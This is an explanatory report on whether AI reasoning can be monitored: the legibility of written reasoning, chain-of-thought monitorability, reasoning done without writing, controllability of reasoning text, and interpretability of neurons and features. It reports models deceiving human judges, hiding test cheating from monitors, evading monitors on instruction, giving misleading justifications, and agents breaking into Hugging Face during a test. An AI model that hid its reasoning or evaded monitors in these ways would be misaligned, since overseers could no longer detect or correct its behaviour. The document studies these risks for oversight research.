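Suppose the weaker model is right 20%, 40%, 80% and 100% of the time after seeing a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the reasoning. The transfer utility is 60%. If its accuracy instead stays at 20% until it sees all of the reasoning, the transfer utility is 40%, because the earlier steps didn't help it reach the answer.

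Roytburg and colleagues collected 84,396 reasoning texts from 12 open-weight models, covering competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They measured each model's transfer utility, meaning how useful its reasoning was to two weaker models with 1 billion and 3.8 billion parameters. More accurate models tended to have lower transfer utility, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS 120B was the most accurate, at 81%, but ranked 11th for transfer utility.

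There were large exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the most accurate models, at 70%, and had the highest transfer utility. DeepSeek-R1 was about as accurate and ranked third. Magistral-Small ranked last despite being less accurate than both. With only 12 models, the correlation is less certain than its narrow confidence interval (−0.42 to −0.36) suggests. It is only about −0.17 when calculated from the models' overall ranks alone.

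Three pairs of models from the same family give a better idea of the effect of size:

| | Smaller model: accuracy | Smaller model: transfer utility rank | Larger model: accuracy | Larger model: transfer utility rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS (20B and 120B) | 76% | 9th | 81% | 11th |
| Gemma 3 (12B and 27B) | 49% | 7th | 53% | 8th |
| Qwen3 (4B and 8B) | 64% | 6th | 57% | 5th |

The larger model ranked lower in two pairs and higher in the third. The more accurate model ranked lower in all three, but only by one or two places.

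Writing style matters more than scale or domain fine-tuning. Longer reasoning had higher transfer utility (correlation 0.68). Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 write at length and repeat themselves, while the Gemma and GPT-OSS models are concise. Length does not explain the link between transfer utility and accuracy, though, since the correlation was still −0.37 after the researchers controlled for length. The ranking also changed little when they left out everything after the answer first appeared, so it did not depend mainly on how early a text gave away the answer.

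Transfer utility also predicted how well a weak monitor could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, at least in mathematics. The researchers scored monitors from 0 to 1 on catching wrong solutions and avoiding false alarms. When a solution contained a planted error, a monitor scored 0.93 on Kimi-K2-Thinking's reasoning and 0.83 on GPT-OSS 120B's. On the models' own mistakes, it scored 0.80 for Kimi-K2-Thinking and 0.47 for GPT-OSS 120B. The smaller GPT-OSS 20B was easier to check than the 120B model, with a score of 0.63 on its own mistakes.

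On the science questions, the relationship disappeared once the researchers controlled for length. A small model can check a line of algebra but may not know the facts needed to check a claim about chemistry. A medical auditor without the relevant knowledge could face the same problem, even when the reasoning is clear.

### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Developers can train models directly for legibility. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that training a model only to solve grade-school maths problems correctly made its solutions hard for people to evaluate in a limited time. They therefore set up a game between a large "prover" model and a smaller "verifier" model.

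In each round, the verifier learns to predict whether solutions are correct. The prover then earns a reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. The next verifier trains on both kinds, so it gets better at spotting subtle errors, and the helpful prover has to write solutions that the verifier can distinguish from convincing wrong ones.

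Over the rounds, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, although only the small model had judged solutions during training. They judged the sneaky prover's solutions less accurately, so the training also made that prover better at deceiving people.

The helpful prover, which was trained to be legible, was more accurate than the model the researchers started with but less accurate than one trained only for correctness. They call this loss a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes to avoid it by training one model to solve problems and another to translate its solutions into a checkable form. That could work well for checking mathematics. It would be less useful to an auditor who wants to know what the first model's answer depended on, because the translator can write a sound argument that the first model never used.

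### How ordinary training changes the reasoning text

Most training does not aim to make reasoning legible, but it can still affect how much an auditor learns from reading it. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) tracked two small models during reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Their main method was to plant hints in questions and have another model, the monitor, judge from the reasoning whether a hint had changed the answer. They scored the monitor by multiplying the share of influenced answers it judged correctly by the share of uninfluenced answers it judged correctly, so 80% on each gives 0.64. Hase and Potts used the square root of this product.

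Scores usually rose early in training and then levelled off or fell. The size of the gain depended on the training material:

| Training material | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Following detailed instructions | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All types combined | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

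Specialising a model in a field did not reliably make its reasoning in that field easier to monitor. After training on science, the 4B model scored slightly lower for monitorability on science questions and much lower on code. Gains in ability sometimes came with higher monitorability scores and sometimes with lower ones.

Training on very hard problems produced an average score of 0.21, compared with 0.39 for easy ones. Raising the limit on reasoning length during training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowered the score from 0.36 to 0.29. Longer reasoning has higher transfer utility, but that finding comes from a different test, in which a weak model has to finish a solution and can use every extra step. When a monitor is looking for signs of a hint, longer reasoning gives it more text to search.

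Xiong and colleagues also looked at attention, which is how strongly each part of a model's text draws on earlier parts. As scores rose, the answers drew more on the question and less on the reasoning. A higher score may therefore mean that the reasoning mentions hints more reliably, without the answer depending more on that reasoning.

Training can also make reasoning less informative by accident. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that this can happen even when training penalises only bad outputs and never bad reasoning, which some researchers had proposed as a way to keep reasoning honest. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Faulty rewards cause similar problems. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes working out what a reward favours, describing that goal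 in the model's prompt during training, and teaching the model to mention it in its reasoning even without the description.

#### Rewarding informative reasoning

A more general approach is to reward reasoning that helps predict the output. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, have a model answer each question several times and compare the results. For a question x, reasoning z and output o, the reward is

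r = (1 / |o|) × [log P(o | x, z) − log (average of P(o | x, z′) over all the sampled reasoning texts z′)],

where |o| is the length of the output in tokens. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of three other reasoning texts. The average is 0.35, so the part in brackets is log(0.8 / 0.35) ≈ 0.83. If the output is equally likely whichever text comes before it, the reward is zero, because the reasoning gives no clue to what the model will do.

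A model could earn this reward by inventing a private code. An earlier paper on the same method, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, notes that reasoning can contain information that a monitor cannot extract. Anwar and colleagues therefore also penalise the model for changing which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning, which discourages it from giving existing words new meanings.

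The researchers first tried the method on reasoning that they had damaged on purpose. Training GPT-OSS 120B to reason more briefly had lowered its score for readability and completeness from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on science questions. The new training recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

Another model had learned to cheat on coding tests and hide this from a monitor. After the new training, the share of problems on which it cheated fell from 86% to 27%, and the share of cheats the monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37%. Without the penalty for changing what follows the reasoning, the monitor caught 55% of cheats but wrongly flagged 20% of the solutions that involved no cheating, compared with 4% when the penalty was used.

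The method had less effect on GPT-OSS 120B when its reasoning was undamaged. Using Du and colleagues' test, Anwar and colleagues found at least one consequential passage in 42% of its reasoning texts before the training and up to 46% afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. The texts that scored 46% were also about 60% longer, so an auditor would have much more to read for little or no gain.

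## Reasoning that is not written down

A model's chain of thought shows an auditor only the reasoning that the model writes down. A model that works out its answer internally may write very little, or may write something that played no part in the answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called the chance to oversee models by reading their reasoning "new and fragile". In a later talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) gave two reasons why this chance exists. The design of current language models forces them to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks, and they struggle to keep information out of that text even when told to. Tests from 2026 suggest that both conditions are weakening.

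### Why models need to write

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer works on the output of the layer below it, and the top layer produces the next token. A model can therefore take only as many sequential steps before producing a token as it has layers, however hard the question is. Each token it writes becomes part of the input, so the model can start again from the bottom layer with its result so far.

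Suppose a model has four layers, each of which can do one operation. The task is a calculation with 12 operations, such as doubling a number and then subtracting 3, where each operation needs the result of the one before. The model can do four operations before it has to write down a running total, so it writes one after the fourth operation and another after the eighth, then gives the answer. An auditor can check both totals and knows that the answer depends on them, because the model could not have reached it without them.

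Three changes would let the model write less:

| Model | Operations it can do before writing | Running totals it has to write |
|---|---|---|
| Four layers, one operation per layer | 4 | 2 |
| Eight layers, one operation per layer | 8 | 1 |
| Four layers, two operations per layer | 8 | 1 |
| Four layers, used three times before writing | 12 | 0 |

Each of these changes has a counterpart in real models, although real models do not divide their work so neatly. Larger models usually have more layers. Better training can teach a model to do more in each layer. Developers can also build models that run data through the same layers several times before writing anything, a design called a looped transformer or recurrent depth. Looping adds no parameters, so it does not show up in a parameter count.

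The last model in the table might still write running totals without needing them. Even if the totals were all correct, an auditor could no longer assume that the answer came from them. The same problem arose with the larger models that Lanham and colleagues tested, which often gave the same answer with and without written reasoning.

Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to measure how much sequential computation an architecture allows between one piece of readable text and the next. Doubling the number of layers or looping through them would increase this depth. Teaching each layer to do two operations would not, even though it reduces the model's need to write out its reasoning just as much as doubling the layers does. The measure also counts ordinary written reasoning as readable, even if training has made it illegible in practice. It therefore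 puts a limit on what a model could do internally, but an auditor still has to test what the model actually does.

### How far models get without writing

No-CoT (no chain-of-thought) capability is how hard a problem a model can solve without writing any reasoning. Researchers usually express it as a time horizon, which is how long a person typically needs for tasks that the model, answering almost at once, gets right half the time.

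*Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimated this horizon for mathematics problems and found that it was doubling every nine months. The result depends partly on how the models are prompted, since Greenblatt had also found that repeating the problem in the prompt made them substantially more accurate. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* used a broader set of 43 benchmarks, including coding, general knowledge and tool use. Across 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, the horizon doubled about once a year.

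OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was far above both trends. The company's safety report on the model, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), includes AISI's test results on competition mathematics. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports tests of the model on the same broad set of tasks as the Redwood study.

| Model | Tasks | Horizon without written reasoning | Source |
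|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Mathematics | 3.5 minutes | Greenblatt |
| GPT-5.5 | 43 benchmarks | About 3 minutes | Redwood Research |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Competition mathematics | 3.6 minutes | AISI, in the system card |
| GPT-6 Astra | Competition mathematics | 30.9 minutes | AISI, in the system card |
| GPT-6 Astra | 43 benchmarks | Probably 15 to 40 minutes | *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* |

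凤凰网科技 attributed slightly higher figures to AISI, about 40 minutes for Astra and at most 6 minutes for earlier models. By either set of figures, the horizon grew much faster than researchers had predicted. The Redwood study's median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that the horizon would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes around the end of the decade.

The size of the jump is uncertain. AISI warned that its estimate for Astra could be too high if the test problems had appeared in the model's training data. On the broader test, Astra solved so many tasks that few were left to show where its ability ran out. To get an estimate, the researchers had to assume that it would fail every task in a hypothetical set that would take people between 2 and 96 hours. They put the plausible range at 8 minutes to an hour, and even the low end is more than twice the figure for GPT-5.5.

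Astra improved most clearly on tasks that require several steps in order. One is a chain of lookups, such as finding the manager of Anna's manager's manager from a list of who reports to whom. Xin's much smaller models needed to write out their steps on a similar task, which involved tracking swaps between boxes.

Many professional judgements take much less than half an hour, including some that an auditor of a medical model would want to check. If a horizon measured mostly on puzzles and mathematics carries over to diagnosis, which it may not, a model like Astra could make such a judgement without writing down any of its reasoning. Redwood Research treats the horizon as a lower bound on how much reasoning a model could do without writing it down, because a model can also reason internally while it is writing.

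### The link with perplexity

In a November 2026 study, OpenAI linked lower perplexity to better reasoning without writing and found that some changes to a model's architecture also improve this kind of reasoning.

The connection with perplexity makes sense because ordinary text often gives answers without showing the working. Suppose a 100-token page includes a single-token total that follows from earlier figures. A model that cannot do the sum internally might give the correct total a probability of 0.1, while one that can might give it 0.9. If the two models predict the other 99 tokens equally well, the second model's perplexity is lower by a factor of 9^(1/100) ≈ 1.02, for example 4.89 instead of 5.00. Because pretraining rewards lower perplexity, it also rewards doing the sum internally.

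The same example shows why perplexity is only a rough guide. A fall from 5.00 to 4.89 could come from a large improvement at mental arithmetic or from slightly better guesses at common words across the whole page, and an auditor who knew only the two perplexities could not tell which.

Across the models with published figures, though, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presents evidence that a base model's perplexity correlates strongly with the finished model's no-CoT capability, and that changes in architecture can add to the effect. Models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and newer, so the correlation can't separate the effect of perplexity from that of size. The practical result for an auditor is much the same either way, because pretraining aims for lower perplexity, and developers who succeed at it will tend to produce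 models with less need to write out their reasoning. This link also bears on proposals to limit models by their perplexity.

draganover wants every leading developer to publish the relationship between its base models' perplexity and their no-CoT time horizons, as OpenAI has done. Outsiders could then estimate how much a new model might do without writing, even before they could test it.

### Whether models can control what they write

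A model that needs to write out its reasoning might still disguise it. CoT controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about its own reasoning text, is an early warning of this. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, tested it with more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined a question from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain words. The score was the share of reasoning texts that followed the instruction.

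The 13 models tested scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instructions and then kept breaking them, so they had understood what was asked. Telling a model that someone was monitoring it raised its score slightly. An automated search for better prompts raised scores on the instructions used in the search, but the improvement carried over poorly to new ones.

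Controllability scores rose with model size and fell with longer reasoning. A 7B OLMo-3 model's score fell more than tenfold over one run of reinforcement learning on mathematics. At the time, OpenAI judged that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring.

In its November study, eight months later, the company found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can each increase controllability. This finding seems to contradict the earlier one, but several differences between the two could explain the discrepancy.

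Length is one of them. Suppose a model obeys an instruction in 99% of its sentences, and a single slip counts as failure. It will pass on 82% of 20-sentence texts (0.99^20) but only 13% of 200-sentence texts (0.99^200). If training makes a model's reasoning ten times longer, its score can fall sharply even though it controls each sentence as well as before. Later training that shortens the reasoning would raise the score.

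The content of the training also matters. The OLMo-3 run used only mathematics, while leading models now train on a much wider range of work. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gives this wider range as one reason the company can rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning. He explains that models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AI systems and tool use. OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise the reasoning itself, but it has to supervise many of those interactions, which blurs the boundary between them and the reasoning.

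Very little training may be enough to raise controllability. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, fine-tuned four reasoning models on 240 examples of reasoning that followed instructions. The models' average score on instructions unlike those in training rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. METR thinks a leading developer is unlikely to train for this directly. But a customer who fine-tunes a model on reasoning written in a house style might do something similar unintentionally.

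These explanations are compatible with both findings, though nobody has yet shown how much each contributes. Korbak, who was then at OpenAI, said in September that controllability in the company's models had been increasing over the course of reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models.

OpenAI calls controllability and no-CoT capability imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out, and one that can write in lowercase on request may never try to hide anything. OpenAI acknowledged in its March study that the ideal test would check whether models that already had harmful goals of their own could control their reasoning to avoid detection. It also noted that a narrow set of instructions could make controllability look higher or lower than it is.

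### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

Astra also scored much higher than its predecessors on controllability. To remove the effect of length, OpenAI compared reasoning texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens. Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. In one example, the models had to name an official known as the "masked man on the white horse" without reasoning about the question. The two older models discussed the instruction and possible answers. Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and then answered correctly, so a reader could not tell from its reasoning text where the answer came from.

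Scores were higher in AISI's own test, at 93% for Astra and 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but control weakened considerably over longer stretches of reasoning.

OpenAI also tested monitorability directly, using the methods of *Monitoring Monitorability*. It gave a second model, the monitor, Astra's reasoning, its actions and final answers, or all of these, and tested whether the monitor could identify facts about Astra's behaviour, such as whether a hint had changed its answer.

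| What the monitor could see | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Less monitorable at most lengths, with a smaller gap when the reasoning was longer |
| Actions and final answers only | More monitorable |
| Everything | Less monitorable at most lengths |

Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter reasoning, sometimes almost none, that left out the evidence the monitor needed. On several tests, the difference largely disappeared when OpenAI compared longer reasoning of equal length. An auditor who can control how much a model reasons could therefore recover some of the lost evidence by choosing a high setting.

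More reasoning did not help on every test. In a test of whether a patient's opinion influenced answers to health questions, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning, even when long, gave what looked like an independent justification. Its final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An auditor of a medical product would therefore have learned more from Astra than from GPT-5.6 Sol by reading only the answers, but less by relying on the reasoning. Some other gains from monitoring actions and answers were less meaningful, because they came from the monitor's mistakes about GPT-5.6 Sol.

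In separate tests where OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection, Astra evaded monitors more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did when the monitors had access only to the model's reasoning.

The reasoning that Astra does write down is mostly still readable. AISI found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than the two previous models and uses more phrases with unclear meaning, though some would probably make sense to a reader who knew the context. Access was a bigger obstacle, because outside users normally receive only a summary of the reasoning, and up to 80% of these summaries were missing when AISI ran long simulated cyberattacks.

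Astra is the most extreme case of a broader trend. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows. AISI drew no conclusion about how monitorable Astra is overall, because it did not have time to test the model on long tasks that involve taking actions.

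### The dispute over the cause

Around the time of Astra's release, the technology news outlet The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth. This alarmed many safety researchers. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay that collects much of the public argument, quotes Greenblatt as saying the design may be the worst single development for AI safety so far. Greenblatt understood from the report that Astra looped only a limited amount and still depended on written reasoning. The main worry was that OpenAI or its competitors would add more loops until models did nearly all their reasoning internally. Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, made the same point.

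The critics had a recent example of what auditors could lose. In July 2026, OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Greenblatt, who helped investigate, said the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning to find out what had happened. The critics could also point to OpenAI's earlier position. Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, which asked developers to evaluate and report how monitorable their models are.

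Pachocki replied within hours that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Pachocki agreed that reading models' reasoning was becoming less reliable, but attributed this to causes other than architecture. In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause the rise in controllability, which accompanied the rise in no-CoT capability. Korbak attributed the fall in monitorability to a jump in intelligence, and also ruled out direct training pressure on the reasoning text as a cause.

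The reply reassured some critics about looping. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the report very bad if true, but now described the architecture as less bad than expected. Another researcher compared a small amount of looping to adding more layers, which developers have done for years.

*Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that Astra uses little recurrent depth but doubts that greater capability explains the rest. Its author would have expected a model of Astra's general ability to have a no-CoT horizon of 5 to 9 minutes, well short of 30. The essay also cites the March finding that reinforcement learning lowered controllability, and suggests that OpenAI may have accidentally put pressure on the reasoning text, as Anthropic had done with its own models. It adds that OpenAI's explanation would be the worst if true. A developer can remove a loop or correct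 a training mistake, but has no equivalent fix if reasoning text becomes less informative simply because models become more capable.

The public evidence does not settle the question. If Astra's depth is at most twice GPT-4's, looping alone seems a poor explanation for a horizon that grew almost ninefold from one model to the next. But the horizon is measured in minutes of human time, and nobody has shown that these rise in proportion to depth. Astra's large gains on tasks with many sequential steps are what we would expect from a looped model, which can apply the same skill several times in a row, but a better-trained model without loops could make the same gains. The cleanest test would be to train and compare two models that differ only in whether they have loops. Only OpenAI could do that for Astra, since it has not published the model's design.

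If later models show similar declines, OpenAI expects to be much less confident that its current monitoring can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It is investigating whether future training can reverse the rise in controllability, and whether monitors could read a model's internal activity as well as its text.

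## Whether the internal features of larger models can be interpreted

A model that writes down less of its reasoning still has to compute it, so its internal activity may contain evidence that is missing from the text. Interpretability researchers try to break that activity into parts that a person can name and test.

### Neurons, features and superposition

Each layer of a network turns its input into a new list of numbers, called activations. A neuron produces one of these numbers. A feature is a neuron, or a direction in the space of activations, that responds to one identifiable thing, such as the hospital's marker on an X-ray.

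Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, which makes a network harder to read than if each neuron stood for one feature. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

Suppose that one layer of the X-ray model has two neurons but has to record three features. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

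| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital marker | 1 | 0 |
| Cloudy lung | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Pacemaker | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 reacts to all three features, so an auditor who watches it alone learns little. Later layers can still detect a feature by measuring how far the activity points in its direction. The features interfere when they occur together, but most features are absent from most inputs, so the benefit to the network outweighs the interference.

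### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a few active features out of many. Given activity x, it computes

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Each number in f is the strength of one feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is a feature's direction, so x̂ is an attempt to rebuild the original activity from the active features. Training adjusts the W and b values to minimise

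‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_n).

The first part penalises errors in the rebuilt activity. The second penalises feature strength, which pushes most features to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Suppose an autoencoder has learned the three directions in the table, with both b terms at zero. An X-ray with only the marker, at strength 2, produces the activity (2, 0). The encoder computes 2, −1 and −1 for the three features, ReLU turns these into 2, 0 and 0, and the decoder rebuilds (2, 0) exactly.

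Another X-ray has both the marker and a cloudy lung, each at strength 2, which gives the activity (1, 1.73). The encoder computes 1, 1 and −2, so the correct two features are active, but at half their true strength. The decoder rebuilds (0.5, 0.87), which leaves half of the activity unexplained, and in a real model nobody would know what the missing part contained.

An auditor has to establish whether people can name a model's features, whether the features together cover the model's activity, whether they cause its outputs, and whether they help find problems that simpler methods would miss. Scale can affect each of these differently.

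### Whether people can name what a unit responds to

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the largest early test of interpretability with human participants. They chose 767 units from nine image models with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely activated it, then had to say which of two new images would activate it more. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks.

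When the examples were real photographs, participants were right about 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. They did no better with larger models or with models trained on larger datasets. The oldest network, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), was at least as easy to interpret as models from almost a decade later. When the examples were synthetic images designed to activate the unit, participants tended to score lower on more accurate models.

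These scores came from the easiest version of the test, in which the two new images were the most extreme in the collection. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two models with slightly less extreme images, performance dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples it fell almost to chance. People could recognise what activated a unit most strongly, but this gave them little understanding of its ordinary behaviour.

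#### Using a language model to name neurons

Testing people on every unit of a large model would be too expensive. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI automated the work in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They showed GPT-4 passages with a neuron's activation on each token and asked it to explain what the neuron responded to. They then gave GPT-4 only the explanation and asked it to predict the neuron's activations on other text. They scored each explanation mainly by the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

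Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2 had explanations that scored at least 0.8. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of lecture notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), reports that scores fell sharply as the model under study grew. OpenAI suggested that this was because later layers are harder to explain.

The fall in scores is partly due to the limits of the model writing the explanations. More capable models wrote better explanations, and people still did better than GPT-4. Neurons may also have been the wrong thing to explain. When Bills and colleagues searched one layer for directions that were easy to describe, these scored an average of 0.72 on a more generous version of the test, compared with 0.15 for the layer's neurons.

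Sparse autoencoders search for such directions on a much larger scale. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) applied the same kind of automatic naming to their features and found them much easier to explain than neurons. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that naming 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. At that rate, an auditor could afford to name every feature in a large autoencoder.

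#### The argument that neurons were readable all along

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who had started the neuron-naming project at OpenAI and now works at the start-up Goodfire, returned to InceptionV1, whose last layer had seemed to contain almost no interpretable neurons. With architectural improvements but no change in size or training data, 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons became easy to interpret. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), the neuron for cats and cars responded to a V shape that both share.

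Cammarata trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and judged all of them broadly readable. The smaller networks had coarser concepts. For example, they had one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger networks had separate neurons for particular cars. Under superposition, a network short of neurons would instead combine unrelated things.

Zimmermann and colleagues also found that size had little effect on individual units, but they found newer architectures no easier to read. The methods differ enough to explain some of this disagreement. Their participants were crowd workers who judged images quickly, whereas Cammarata, an expert, spent months on the networks with better tools. An independent test of the improved network using the older method would help resolve the disagreement.

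Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, gives more exact measurements for one model with 35 billion parameters. The researchers had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them. Given a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Predicting a neuron's activity token by token was harder. When the researchers replaced the strong activations with predicted ones, they undid 73%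 of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off.

The choice of text also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a pseudonymous reply to Goodfire, calls for the same tests on gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary web pages may fail on unusual inputs like these, which are often the ones auditors worry about most.

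### How much of the model the features cover

An autoencoder can produce millions of well-named features and still miss what an auditor needs to find. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, then a widely used commercial model. They found features for famous landmarks, bugs in code and many other things. Some features responded to the same idea in several languages and in pictures.

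The features left up to 35% of the variance in the layer's activity unexplained. About two thirds of the 34 million features never activated in a sample of ten million tokens. Claude could name every borough of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. They estimated that finding a feature for something mentioned once in a billion tokens would take an autoencoder with about a billion working features. Rare diseases and rare kinds of misbehaviour could easily be rarer than that.

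OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) describes an autoencoder with 16 million features trained on GPT-4's internal activity. When the researchers replaced that activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of the compute.

They also compared models of different sizes. With the number of active features held constant, larger models needed larger autoencoders to reach the same reconstruction error, and their error fell more slowly as the autoencoder grew. This is some of the clearest evidence that scale makes one part of interpretation harder, although the comparison measured how completely an autoencoder captures a model's activity, not how easily people can name the features it finds.

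A small rise in prediction error can hide a large gap in coverage. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that researchers usually report the damage from inserting an autoencoder into a model on a linear scale of loss (the logarithm of perplexity). But a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because a model that is already good needs far more compute to make the same improvement. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of its compute. Tracing a chain of reasoning through several layers requires several autoencoders, which could do more damage.

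#### How many neurons matter at once

Studying neurons directly avoids the reconstruction problem, because neurons are the model's own parts. When Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8% of activations among the neurons they studied and set the rest to zero, loss rose by 2.9%. If that increase is acceptable, an auditor could ignore more than 90% of those activations.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, used the same 2.9% limit to compare 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. In all four families of dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. But they have so many more neurons that the number needed for each token still rose.

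| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. An auditor who wanted a full account of one token would have about twenty times as many neurons to examine in the largest model, even though the share alone would suggest that it was the easiest to read. The families cover different ranges of size, so the last column cannot be used to rank them.

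inneratom-ai also questioned how far Goodfire's results depend on the kind of model it chose. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks. In two other models of this type, the neurons looked selective largely because this sorting had already grouped similar tokens together. inneratom-ai has not yet run the check on Goodfire's model, where the sorting depends less on the token itself.

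Estimates of overall understanding therefore vary widely. In response to Cammarata's essay, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. This does not directly contradict the 90% figure, which is the share of neurons with one main job. Researchers could identify what each neuron does without understanding how the neurons work together.

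### Whether a feature causes the output

A neuron can reliably fire on some kind of text without affecting how the model handles it. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. The neuron might make a capital letter more likely next, or it might help count sentences. An explanation based on when it fires does not show which.

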